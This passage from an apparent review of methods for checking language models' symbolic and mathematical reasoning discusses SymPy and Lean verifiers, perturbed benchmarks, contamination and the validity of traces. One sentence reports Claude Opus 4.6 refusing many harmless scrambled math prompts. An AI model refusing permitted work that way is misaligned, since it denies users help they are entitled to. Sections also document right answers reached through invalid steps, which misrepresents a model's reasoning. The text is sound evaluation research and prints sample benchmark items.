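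When SymPy was used to choose among 50 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro at each of the 11 hardest problems, the chosen solution was right for six, compared with four for a majority vote and three for a language model grading without SymPy. Only seven of the problems had a correct attempt, so no method of choosing could have got more than seven right. On 14 somewhat easier problems, the majority vote did slightly better than SymPy, with 11 right against 10, and the two tied on 20 competition problems. SymPy's advantage over the majority vote on the hardest problems is promising, but it amounts to two problems.

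The checker handles algebra, standard derivatives and integrals well, but only partly checks limits and approximations. It can't reliably check general calculations with tensors, which describe curved spacetime, or the path integrals of quantum field theory. Gao and colleagues report that it sometimes penalised correct advanced steps because it couldn't verify them. It also passed wrong solutions. In 31% of problems, solutions with different answers tied for the top score, and at most one of those answers can be right. These errors may come from the language model, which interprets each step and writes the script that tests it, even if SymPy calculates everything correctly.

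A negative result from Yin shows that a system can give wrong answers even when its symbolic calculations are reliable. In Yin's system, a language model splits a problem into parts and solves them, a SymPy program verifies the results, and the model combines them. The SymPy program passed all 42 of its own tests, but the full system solved only 16, 15 and 13 of 20 mathematics problems in three runs. The same type of model working alone solved all 20 in every run.

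Yin attributes the errors mainly to how the model split up the problems. SymPy could correctly verify the answer to a part that the model had set up wrongly. The model could also change a correct result when it combined the parts. Checking the final answer caught one such change, where the model gave the interval from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1.

A model that already gets 20 out of 20 can't improve, so the experiment doesn't show that verification is useless. Yin also used only one family of models and didn't measure how often the checks flagged correct work as wrong. The contrast with Gao and colleagues suggests that checking complete solutions is safer than making a model solve problems in pieces so that a program can check each piece.

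### Steps of the wrong size

Proof assistants can check a much wider range of steps than SymPy, but they usually need more detail than people write. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) studied this mismatch in a university linear algebra course. Students wrote proofs in ordinary language, and language models translated each step into a Lean statement and tried to prove it. The system then translated the outcome back into plain English.

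LeanSide first splits the text into the smallest statements that move the argument forward, because one student may write in a single paragraph an argument that another would spread over several lines. It measures the size of each step against a library of intermediate results that students are expected to show in the course. If Lean needs more than one of these results to prove a step, the student gets a warning about a large jump. If Lean needs more than two to complete the whole proof from the student's steps, the proof counts as incomplete. Whether a jump is too large therefore depends on the course, and the same jump might be acceptable in a more advanced one.

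The study covered 137 proofs from 23 sessions. Among correct steps that LeanSide had translated faithfully, it rejected only 40 of 1,020, or 4%. But a proof contains many steps, and the system reported an error in 11 of 56 fully correct proofs and called another four incomplete. Some rejections occurred because a student used an uncommon method and the library, which was built around expected solutions, lacked the results Lean needed to prove those steps. LeanSide is therefore more likely to reject a correct proof if its designers didn't anticipate the method, even though it doesn't compare proofs with a reference line by line.

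Translation also caused the opposite error. Experts judged that LeanSide had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps. In 12 of these, it had silently repaired a small mistake, such as a missing transpose that made two matrices impossible to multiply. Lean can't express such a product, so the translating model kept adjusting the statement until Lean accepted it. Some students found their mistakes by noticing that the system's version differed from theirs. An automatic grader that relied on the same translation would have given them credit for a step they hadn't written.

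Lean's error messages were often too detailed to be useful. Only 61 of 97 messages about individual steps explained the mistake as a human helper would. The others fell short mainly because Lean had failed on a small detail that the student considered obvious. The hints drawn from the library did better, with 11 of 13 judged understandable.

A powerful checker can also fill gaps that the student should have filled. Some students wrote the conclusion as their last step without a full argument, and on simpler problems LeanSide proved it for them. The large-jump warning exposed these gaps. Without that warning, a grader could not tell whether the student or the proof assistant had supplied the missing reasoning.

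## Changing the problem while keeping the mathematics

A model that had memorised a whole derivation would pass every check described so far. To find out whether a model applies rules that carry over to new problems, researchers change a problem without changing the rules needed to solve it, then see whether the model still solves it. They call such a change a perturbation. A computer algebra library makes this easy, because it can apply the same change to the problem and its answer.

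The product (2x + 3)(4x + 5) expands to 8x² + 22x + 15. A program could rename x to t, which changes the answer to 8t² + 22t + 15, or swap the factors, which leaves the answer unchanged. It could also replace the numbers, as in (27x + 38)(49x + 56), which expands to 1,323x² + 3,374x + 2,128. Anyone who can expand brackets can solve all of these versions. A model that succeeds with x and regularly fails with t must be relying on something other than the rules of algebra.

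A failure on the larger numbers is harder to interpret. It could come from errors in the model's logic or in its arithmetic, as Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. Longer problems and unfamiliar symbols can also lower a score, a difficulty that arose earlier in the transfer tests on polynomials. Testers can separate some of these causes with controls, for example by comparing two changes that add the same number of characters.

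A steady score can also be misleading, because a model trained on many renamed problems could handle renaming without having learned a rule that applies to anything else.

### Perturbed derivations in 2023

Meadows and colleagues applied this idea to the derivations from their random-operation generator. They set two kinds of yes-or-no question. In step classification, the input is a derivation of two, three or four steps with its annotations, and the model predicts whether the last equation is the one the last annotation should produce. In half of the examples, the program replaces the last equation with one from a different operation or different inputs. In calculus classification, the input is an expression, a variable and a result, such as log(x), x and 1/x, and the model predicts whether the result is the correct derivative or integral. The incorrect results look similar to the correct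 ones.

They trained five encoders on these tasks, all versions of BERT, SciBERT or MathBERT. Encoders are fairly small Transformers that classify text instead of writing it. They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without special training, giving four labelled examples in each prompt. The prompts didn't ask for written reasoning before the answer (chain-of-thought), so the scores may understate what GPT-4 could do even at the time.

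Meadows and colleagues made four changes:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | E(n, x) = n + x | α(β, γ) = β + γ |
| Swap sides | E(n, x) = n + x | n + x = E(n, x) |
| Replace the annotation | exponential, line 1 | differentiate, line 1, x |
| Turn expressions into equations | log(x); x; 1/x | Q(x) = log(x); x; dQ(x)/dx = 1/x |

Replacing the annotation reverses the correct verdict. Suppose line 1 is Q(x) = log(x) and the last equation is e^(Q(x)) = x. This equation is right if the annotation specifies the exponential and wrong if it specifies the derivative. A model that judges only whether the equation looks plausible will give the same verdict in both cases.

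The next table shows the percentage of correct verdicts in step classification, averaged over the three lengths. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Unchanged | Variables renamed | Sides swapped | Annotation replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders (average) | 79.4 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 64.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 57.8 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 75.7 | 52.2 |

Renaming and swapping hardly affected GPT-4, but replacing the annotation lowered its performance almost to the level of guessing. The prompt partly explains this drop. Its four examples always ended with the same operation as the original question, so after the replacement they illustrated the wrong operation. The encoders had no examples in their input, yet their average on four-step derivations still fell from 68.0% to 48.4%.

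The largest drops came in calculus classification. Meadows and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted results that are correct with the share of correct results that the model accepts. When expressions became equations, the F1 scores of the two SciBERT models on integration fell from about 97 to 15.8 and 17.0. A model that always answered "yes" would score 67. The SciBERT models' accuracy was still about 54%, which, combined with their F1 scores, implies that they accepted only about 9% of the correct results and 1% or less of the wrong ones. They rejected nearly everything, probably because none of their training inputs contained an equals sign.

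The same change raised GPT-4's F1 score from 60.0 to 68.5 on integration and from 55.2 to 72.9 on differentiation. The original input didn't name the operation, but the new derivative sign revealed it. The change therefore added information to the question while keeping the mathematics the same.

The encoders also did worse on easier problems. They had trained on expressions with at least two variables, such as cos(ax) − z, and their average accuracy dropped from 88.8% to 59.0% on expressions with one variable, such as cos(x). This drop is harder to explain away because the one-variable problems are mathematically simpler and need no new symbols. Similarly, a SciBERT model trained on four-step derivations scored 71% on derivations of that length but 53% on two-step ones, where GPT-4 scored 77.5%. The encoders must have depended heavily on patterns specific to their training data.

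Meadows and colleagues' own results for step classification don't support their stronger claim of a complete failure to generalise. The encoders still judged 72% of the renamed derivations correctly. An encoder judged the original correctly and every changed version wrongly in only 3% to 9% of cases.

### One hundred problems in 35,368 versions

In *ASyMOB*, Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026) ask language models to solve problems rather than judge solutions. They started with 100 university-level seed problems: 30 integrals, 23 differential equations, 22 series, 15 limits and 10 problems on hypergeometric functions, a large family of functions defined by series. The problems contain almost no words, so a model can't fail by misreading a word problem.

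Shalyt and colleagues added two to five letters to each seed by hand. The letters stand for constants, and setting them all to 1 gives back the seed. The new problem must require essentially the same technique as the seed. For example, they would accept changing the integral of x²eˣ to the integral of x²e^(Fx), because integration by parts still works, but they would reject x^(2B)eˣ, whose integral requires a more advanced function.

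A program then produces the other versions. It removes letters in every possible combination, or replaces them with random numbers of up to ten digits or with complicated expressions that equal 1. The table shows versions of one seed, a limit as x approaches 0.

| Version | Expression | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | (2 tan(x/2) / x)^(3/x²) | e^(1/4) |
| Symbolic | A · (2 tan(Bx/2) / (Bx))^(3C/(Bx)²) | A · e^(C/4) |
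| Numeric | 17 · (2 tan(91x/2) / (91x))^(3 · 57/(91x)²) | 17 · e^(57/4) |
| Equivalence | (2 tan(x/2) / x)^(3(sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx))/x²) | e^(1/4) |

Across all the models, the average success rate was 74.6% on the seeds and 46.8% on the full set of 35,368 problems. The second figure depends heavily on the mix of versions. Equivalence versions, which make up 55% of the set, were the hardest, averaging about 42%. Symbolic versions averaged about 58% but make up less than 4% of the set. A different mix of the same problems could have given an overall score well above 50%.

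The differences between models are more informative. This table gives the results for seven of the models without code tools, and for SymPy by itself. The repeated-draws column covers 100 random sets of two- or three-digit numbers per seed.

| Model | Seeds | Symbolic | Numeric | Repeated draws | Equivalence | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 84.7 | 78.5 |
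| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 75.2 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 51.2 | 53.4 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 58.8 | 38.7 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 48.2 | 39.2 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 21.6 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
| SymPy | 100 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 57.8 | 21.9 | 39.2 |

The top three models beat Gemini 2.0 Flash by only 7 or 8 points on the seeds, but by more than 20 on the full set. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that robustness may have jumped between generations of models. The order of the top three is not meaningful, because the margin of error is about 2.4 points either way. It would be half a point if the 35,368 problems were independent, but a model that solves one version of a seed tends to solve the others, so the problems carry about as much information as 1,440 independent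 ones.

The top three models are all reasoning models, which developers train to write long working before they answer. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base network further to reason in this way, so the two models allow a fairly direct comparison. R1 scored twice as high as V3 on equivalence versions. Shalyt and colleagues had confirmed that the models could simplify each inserted expression on its own, so V3 could probably apply most of the rules it needed. It failed when it had to apply several of them before starting on the original problem.

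### Length, letters and numbers

Shalyt and colleagues tested how much of the drop comes from longer problems. In one version, the program replaces every letter with 1, which leaves the seed with a few superfluous 1s. Some expressions grew by only 3% to 4%, yet in some cases this version cut the success rate by half or more. Neither length nor heavier arithmetic can explain such a large drop, since multiplying by 1 is trivial. This is the best evidence in the study that some models had learned what familiar problems look like.

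They also compared letters with one-digit numbers, which add the same number of characters, and found the letters harder. They take this as further evidence that the models have difficulty with the mathematics and not just with length. That may be right, but the letters also create more work. A model can replace 3 × 4 with 12, but it has to carry A and B through every line to the final answer.

Many models did worse when long numbers replaced the letters in a problem, even though a model that can solve the symbolic version could solve any numeric version by working with letters and inserting the numbers at the end. DeepSeek-V3 scored 16 points lower on repeated numeric draws than on symbolic versions. Arithmetic errors could account for much of this gap, and a person who multiplied everything out too early would make the same mistakes.

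Shalyt and colleagues conclude that the strongest models show signs of real generalisation in symbolic mathematics. This fits poorly with their other conclusion, which extends to symbolic mathematics an earlier claim, based on school word problems, that current language models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning. Their results support the first conclusion for the top three models. The second is plausible for the weaker models, but a model that still solves about 80% of the equivalence versions must be doing more than recognising the seeds.

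Their grader checks only the final answer. It extracts the last formula and counts it as correct if it matches the reference either in SymPy or at five random points. The scores therefore don't measure whether the model's steps were valid. The averages also exclude the answers, about 4%, that the grader couldn't turn into a SymPy expression. Shalyt and colleagues think that most of these were broken answers, so the reported scores are probably slightly too high.

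### Code tools and failures of computer algebra

Some of the models could also run Python code, and Shalyt and colleagues tested them with a prompt that asked them to do so. Using code raised GPT-4o's score from 40% to 76% on the seeds and from 16.8% to 35.3% overall. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 3 points overall, but o4-mini lost 2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 9.

A likely reason is that a model that hands a problem straight to SymPy inherits SymPy's weaknesses. SymPy solved all 100 seeds, but only because Shalyt and colleagues had used computer algebra to validate the seeds when they chose them. It solved just 21.9% of the equivalence versions. One of the inserted expressions that it couldn't reduce to 1 is

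sinh(log(Qx + √(Q²x² + 1))) / (Qx).

The logarithm is the inverse sinh of Qx, so the numerator simplifies to Qx and the fraction to 1. The language models could do this. For the symbolic version of the limit above, the online system WolframAlpha returned a wrong answer instead of no answer.

GPT-4o and the computer algebra systems failed on the same integral when each was used alone. GPT-4o had considered a suitable substitution but still got the answer wrong. When Shalyt and colleagues prompted it to simplify the integral by substitution and then pass the result to Mathematica, the combination solved it. This is only one example, but it suggests that for some problems the model is better at choosing an approach and the software is better at carrying it out.

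*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was not clearly more robust to variations of school word problems when it repeatedly ran code than when it reasoned in words alone.

### Memorised problems and fresh ones

Perturbation also helps with contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data. If the tester changes the numbers in a published problem so that the answer changes, having memorised the original answer doesn't help the model.

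Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this in *VeRA* to measure how much familiarity inflates scores. For each problem in a benchmark, a language model writes a template and two programs, one that draws new values for the template and one that calculates the answer. The second program must reproduce the original problem's known answer. Experts checked all 220 competition-level items and accepted every one. The table gives average accuracy for 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

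| Benchmark | Original problems | New versions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 94.85 | 95.20 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, less widely used) | 58.34 | 57.30 |
| AIME 2025 (school competition) | 79.21 | 72.13 |
| AIME 2024 (school competition) | 84.46 | 70.25 |

New values could make a competition problem harder, because its author may have chosen the original numbers to work out neatly. Beyond-AIME serves as a control. Its problems are at least as hard as those of AIME and were altered by the same process, but they have circulated less, and accuracy on them hardly changed. AIME 2025 has been public for a shorter time than AIME 2024, and accuracy on it dropped by half as much. Cheng and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the original problems caused the drop. This is a reasonable reading, but confirming it would require the training data, which only the developers have.

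Some models had benefited much more than others. MiniMax M2 lost 29 points on AIME 2024, and GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth. In individual failures, models carried over a feature of the original solution that no longer applied, such as the assumption that a grid was square.

Shalyt and colleagues recommend regenerating their dataset before testing a new model. To measure how much knowing the seeds could help a model, they put the original problem and its answer in the prompt. On the version with superfluous 1s, which has the same answer as the seed, success rose by 2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 27% for GPT-4o and 43.5% for Nemotron Super. On versions with three letters or three-digit numbers, the gains were only 2%, 5.1% and 6.8%, so memorising the seeds helps little there. Memorisation is a greater risk with the equivalence versions because they keep the seed's answer. A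 model that recognised the seed could write e^(1/4) without simplifying anything.

Regeneration produces new numbers, but people placed the letters in the symbolic versions by hand, so those versions would stay the same each time unless someone wrote new ones.

### Training on the generator

Newly generated problems don't protect a test from a model that has trained on the program that generates them. Shalyt and colleagues call this "methodological contamination" and argue that it could be good, since a model that improves on regenerated problems must have understood the mathematics more deeply.

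Lample and Charton's 2019 integration networks are a counterexample. The one trained only on backward examples solved nearly all new backward problems but failed on most forward ones.

The same could happen with the equivalence versions. They draw on only ten expressions that equal 1, five easy and five hard. A model trained on enough of these versions could learn to delete the ten patterns wherever they occur. It would do very well on a regenerated dataset but might fail on a new expression that equals 1. To detect this, a tester would have to leave one kind of expression, such as the hyperbolic ones, out of training and use it only in the test.

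Cheng and colleagues give similar advice for their own templates, which can also produce training data. Testing a model on new draws from a template used in training shows whether it can repeat a known calculation with new values, while testing it on templates held out of training shows whether it can handle a new calculation. The high scores in polynomial simplification come from the first kind of test, since the training and test problems came from the same generator with the same limits. The tests of transfer to larger coefficients, higher degrees and more terms go somewhat further, but they still use the same three types of step.

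### Models released in 2026

The models in the table for Shalyt and colleagues' dataset all date from 2025 or earlier. Researchers have tested newer models mostly on problems in ordinary language, where the changes affect the wording or layout as well as the formulas.

Golikov and colleagues rewrote AIME problems in 13 ways that keep every number and the answer. Some versions reverse the word order or write the text in zigzags across a grid, and every prompt includes instructions for undoing the change. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B, two smaller open models. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 52%, mainly because it refused to process many of the scrambled prompts.

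These drops are weak evidence about how well the models handle mathematical rules, because a model first has to decode the text. Two of the open models scored zero on versions that scattered the letters of each word, which suggests that they never recovered the problem. All the models did fairly well on changes closer to renaming, such as replacing words with defined substitutes.

Deeper rewrites may still lower accuracy. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) took problems from the Putnam competition for university students and either only renamed things or rewrote the problem while keeping the plan of the proof. Rewriting lowered the scores of 18 models much more than renaming did, and the gap was no smaller for the strongest models. Renaming can also lower accuracy. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists it among the changes its organisers use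 to disrupt frontier models, along with typing errors and irrelevant information. The organisers give examples of problems on which accuracy fell, but these don't show how common such failures are.

An average can also hide failures on individual versions of a problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to get all four versions right four times each, their average fell to 85.8%. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster in particular questions. Most of them involved reading images, and Kelly and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that some earlier model had got wrong. The method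 would suit generated algebra, since a program can produce as many versions of a polynomial as the tester wants, and a model that has learned to expand brackets should get all of them right.

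## Correct answers with invalid steps

Most of the tests with changed problems grade only the final answer, so a model could pass them with faulty working. Mazdarani and Toxtli's tricky traces, for example, contain an error but end with the right answer. A right answer is good evidence of right steps only if models rarely write derivations like that.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that claims about reasoning need direct evidence that the intermediate steps are correct, preferably from a mechanical check, because a model can also reach right answers through shortcuts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that base models, which have only learned to predict text, frequently get right answers through flawed reasoning. However, it uses another language model to judge the steps, and such graders also make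 mistakes. Measuring flawed reasoning more exactly requires problems whose steps a program can check.

### Word problems built from a dependency graph

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, describe a generator called iGSM that produces unlimited school-style word problems with worked solutions. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, use this example, here in more natural English:

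- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- How many organs does each salt marsh have?

The biology is nonsense, but the problem has a definite answer:

| Step | Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
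| 1 | w, ilea per manatee | given | 18 |
| 2 | A, manatees per salt marsh | 3 + w | 21 |
| 3 | Q, salivary glands per manatee | A | 21 |
| 4 | m, organs per manatee | Q + w | 16 |
| 5 | z, organs per salt marsh | A × m | 14 |

All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 = 39 becomes 16. This keeps the numbers small, so a model that fails has probably made a logical error. The solution doesn't involve the walruses. It also requires two quantities that aren't mentioned in the problem, the totals in steps 4 and 5, which the model has to infer from the fact that ilea and salivary glands are organs.

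The generator starts with a dependency graph, in which arrows lead from each quantity to the quantities calculated from it. It then writes one sentence for each stated quantity, shuffles the sentences and adds a question. The stored solution calculates only the quantities needed to answer the question, each after the ones it depends on. The number of operations measures difficulty. Copying a value or stating a constant counts as one operation, so the example has five.

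Because the generator keeps the graph, a program can check a model's trace, the steps it writes before its answer. After reading the trace, Puduppully and colleagues' checker tests four things:

- Every symbol has a definition before its first use.
- Every step uses exactly the inputs that the graph prescribes.
- The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
- The trace ends with the quantity in the question.

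Step 5 above would fail the arithmetic test if it gave 15. Step 4 would fail the test of inputs if it used A + w instead of Q + w, even though A and Q are both 21. This test is stricter than mathematics requires, because the problem states that Q equals A.

The checker is also too lenient because it doesn't test how a step combines its inputs. In one problem, an enclosure holds 2 geckos with 6 bones each, 7 crocodiles with 0 bones each, and 1 lizard with 8 bones, for a total of 20 bones. A model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the lizard's bone count and the number of lizards by the crocodiles' bone count, and got 22 (modulo 23). The trace passed because it used all the right quantities and contained no arithmetic errors.

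iGSM uses a graph and modular arithmetic where the polynomial dataset uses computer algebra. Otherwise the two designs are similar, since in both a small Transformer learns only from valid derivations and a program can check what it writes. If models trained only on valid steps write invalid ones on the way to right answers in iGSM, models trained on algebra might do the same.

The percentages are less likely to carry over. In iGSM, multiplying by zero can erase an earlier error, which can't happen in Agarwal and colleagues' polynomials because their coefficients are positive. An iGSM model can also use the original problem and ignore its own steps, unlike a model that is given only the previous line.

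### The argument that these models learn to reason

Ye and colleagues trained GPT-2-style Transformers on iGSM and concluded that the models learn to reason instead of memorising solutions. To guard against memorisation, they ensured that no solution template in the test set occurred in training, where a template is a solution with its numbers and names removed. Problems with 21 operations have at least 90 trillion templates.

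Their first argument is that the models solve longer problems than any in their training data. A 12-layer model trained on problems with up to 15 operations solved about 99% of problems with 15 operations and 77% of those with 23. In a harder version of the dataset, a model trained on problems with up to 21 operations solved 84% of those with 32. A solution counted as correct only if every step passed their checker, so these figures are closer to the accuracy of whole solutions than to the accuracy of final answers.

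Ye and colleagues also take the shortness of the solutions as a sign of planning. On ordinary test problems, the models almost never calculated a quantity that the question didn't need. To leave out such quantities, a model has to work out what the question depends on before it writes the first step. Ye and colleagues found further evidence of planning in the models' internal states.

Accuracy depended strongly on the number of layers. On problems with 32 operations, a 20-layer model solved 87%, while a 4-layer model with about twice as many parameters solved 27%. Both had learned to write the same kind of steps. The written steps therefore can't be all of the computation. A model also has to choose each step, and the solution format leaves no room to write down how it makes that choice.

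### How often a right answer follows invalid steps

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the training with models of 124 million parameters, using only valid and minimal traces for problems with up to 15 operations. They then judged the answer and the trace separately on 4,096 new problems at each difficulty level. The table gives percentages.

| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with valid traces | Share of right answers with invalid traces |
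|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 7.5 |
| 21 | 77.8 | 68.1 | 12.5 |
| 22 | 67.8 | 53.2 | 21.4 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 39.7 | 31.6 |

On problems like those in training, right answers almost always come with a valid trace. On problems with 23 operations, nearly a third of the right answers come with an invalid trace. Training for twice as long made little difference.

There are 750 such traces at 23 operations, with these faults:

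| Fault | Traces |
|---|---|
| The checker couldn't read the trace, for example because of an undefined symbol | 352 |
| A step used the wrong inputs but got the right value | 234 |
| A step got a wrong value, which the trace later multiplied by zero | 119 |
| A wrong value affected later steps, but the answer came out right | 20 |
| Other | 25 |

In one problem about enclosures, a wrong intermediate value doesn't change the answer. The number of zebra paddocks is 5 more than the number of animals, and the answer is 9 times the difference between the two. The model got 15 animals instead of 6, but the difference is 5 either way.

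None of the 750 traces failed because of arithmetic. In just over half, a reader could find the fault only by comparing the trace with the problem.

The 31.6% includes some harmless faults, however. One trace failed because it wrote a capital U for a lowercase u. Others swapped one quantity for another of equal value, which might be a justified shortcut or a lucky coincidence. Forgiving every unreadable trace and every wrong input that gave the right value would leave 164 invalid traces, or about 7% of the right answers. That would be too generous, so the share of seriously faulty derivations probably lies between 7% and 31.6%.

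The result also depends on the model. Ye and colleagues reported right answers with valid traces on 76.8% of problems with 23 operations, almost twice the 39.7% in this replication. Even if their model answered every problem correctly, only 23.2% of its right answers would have invalid traces. Two training runs by Puduppully and colleagues differed by more than 10 points in accuracy at this level, but 68% of the right answers had valid traces in both.

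At 23 operations, a right answer is still evidence of valid steps. In the main run, 68% of right answers had a valid trace, compared with 6% of wrong answers. But measuring the link between answers and steps on familiar problems would greatly overestimate it for longer ones.

### Short solutions and re-asked questions

Puduppully and colleagues also question whether minimal solutions show planning. The training traces are all minimal, so the models may have learned to write that way. A model trained instead on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem did the same. At 15 operations, only 40% of its traces were minimal, and 38% of the problems had nothing to leave out.

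Another reason for doubt is that every iGSM training problem asks about the last quantity in the graph, on which nothing else depends. A model that always worked towards that quantity would appear to select the steps the question needs. Keeping the text of the problem but asking about a different quantity would show whether the model uses the question to select its steps. In the salt marsh example, the new question might ask for the number of salivary glands per manatee, which would make steps 4 and 5 unnecessary.

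At 20 operations, re-asking raised the share of right answers with unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. In problems with more irrelevant sentences, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities the models computed were steps towards answering the original question, compared with only 18% to 28% of the unnecessary quantities available. The models seem to work habitually towards the end of the graph.

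More than 90% of the right answers to re-asked questions still had no unnecessary steps, so Puduppully and colleagues go too far in concluding that minimality comes from how iGSM poses its questions. In a similar, earlier test by Ye and colleagues, models averaged fewer than 0.5 unnecessary quantities per solution, even at 32 operations. The models evidently take account of the question most of the time, but a short solution to an ordinary iGSM problem doesn't prove that they did.

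### Training on swapped and shuffled traces

Models trained on valid traces do much better on long problems than models trained only on answers. To test whether validity causes the improvement, Puduppully and colleagues corrupted the training traces but kept the problems and answers unchanged. In one version, they paired every problem with the trace of an unrelated problem. In others, they randomly shuffled the tokens in the first part of each trace and left the remaining sentences intact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

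| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None, only answers | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

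A random guess would be right 1 time in 23, or 4.3%. But a model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because a zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero. Scores of 15% to 18% are therefore close to what a model could get without solving any of the problems.

Asked about the bones of a shark, the swapped model wrote three lines about canned peas and chicken wings and then gave the right answer, 11. It scored 82% overall, but the model trained without any traces scored 88%, so the swapped traces did not help. In that column, 57% of the test problems need five operations or fewer, and a small Transformer can solve these without written steps. On problems needing 15 operations, the swapped model's score fell to 20%.

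This result bears on why written steps help. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) sets out two explanations. The steps may help because they contain useful facts and intermediate values, or because each extra token gives the model more computation before it has to answer. The paper presents evidence favoring the first explanation. In one version of the swapped experiment, each borrowed trace had as many operations as the valid one, so the model got about the same amount of extra text without the useful content. It did just as badly. For long iGSM problems, then, content matters and length alone doesn't help. However, Puduppully and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which meaningless filler tokens did help, on a task that splits into parts a model can work on at the same time.

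The results for shuffled traces are harder to interpret. A model trained on traces with the first 10% of sentences shuffled did as well as the one trained on valid traces. The checker rejects any trace that contains jumbled text, so all of the model's own traces failed, even though the rest of each trace was an ordinary derivation. The shuffled part also kept its names and numbers, and in one trace the readable steps used two correct values, 13 and 22, from the jumbled text.

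The experiment with 30% shuffling is more informative. At 15 operations, that model got 75% right, compared with 25% for the model trained without traces, so its traces helped a great deal even though a reader couldn't have followed how they began. Further shuffling eliminated the benefit on longer problems. Scores were very low with everything shuffled partly because models trained on heavily shuffled traces often failed to stop writing on problems longer than those in training.

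### Maze traces from a search algorithm

The swapped-trace experiment follows an earlier one on mazes, which had a different result. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. Their traces record the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of squares it could explore next. At each step, A* picks the square with the lowest sum of distance travelled from the start and estimated distance left to the goal. It then closes that square and adds its open neighbours to the list.

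The trace has one entry for every square that A* adds to its list or closes. A program can replay these entries and reject a trace that, for example, enters a wall or closes a square that was never on the list. It can also reject a trace if the final path differs from the one the search found.

Each model trained on 500,000 mazes of one kind. Corridor mazes have no loops, while random-wall mazes do. The table gives the percentage of test mazes for which each model found a correct path. The test mazes include cave-like ones, which no model had trained on.

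| Training mazes | Training traces | Corridor mazes | Random-wall mazes | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | none | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Corridor | valid | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Corridor | swapped | 83.3 | 0.2 | 11.7 |
| Random-wall | valid | 40.8 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random-wall | swapped | 45.8 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

Models trained on the traces of unrelated mazes produced no valid traces, yet they did at least as well as models trained on the correct traces, and much better on random-wall mazes. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training from different starting weights, the models trained on unrelated traces still did better on random-wall mazes, scoring 86.8% against 64.9%.

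The models trained on valid traces also sometimes wrote invalid ones before correct paths. On the kind of maze it had trained on, 97.7% of the corridor model's correct paths had a valid trace, compared with 81.1% for the random-wall model. In a separate test, validity fell as the searches got longer, as in iGSM. The share of correct paths with valid traces dropped from 87.9% for search lengths that occurred in training to 51.8% for the longest searches. The model found a correct path in only 16.2% of the mazes with the longest searches.

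Valmeekam and colleagues infer that the meaning of traces isn't why they help. They suggest that consistency matters more, since accuracy dipped when they swapped only some of the training traces and recovered when they swapped all of them. But their test of a larger model doesn't fit this explanation well. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 corridor mazes with traces in English. The table compares its results with those of the smaller models, in percent.

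| Task | Valid traces | Swapped traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor mazes, small model | 79.9 | 83.3 | 10.0 |
| Corridor mazes, Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 98.0 | 99.7 |
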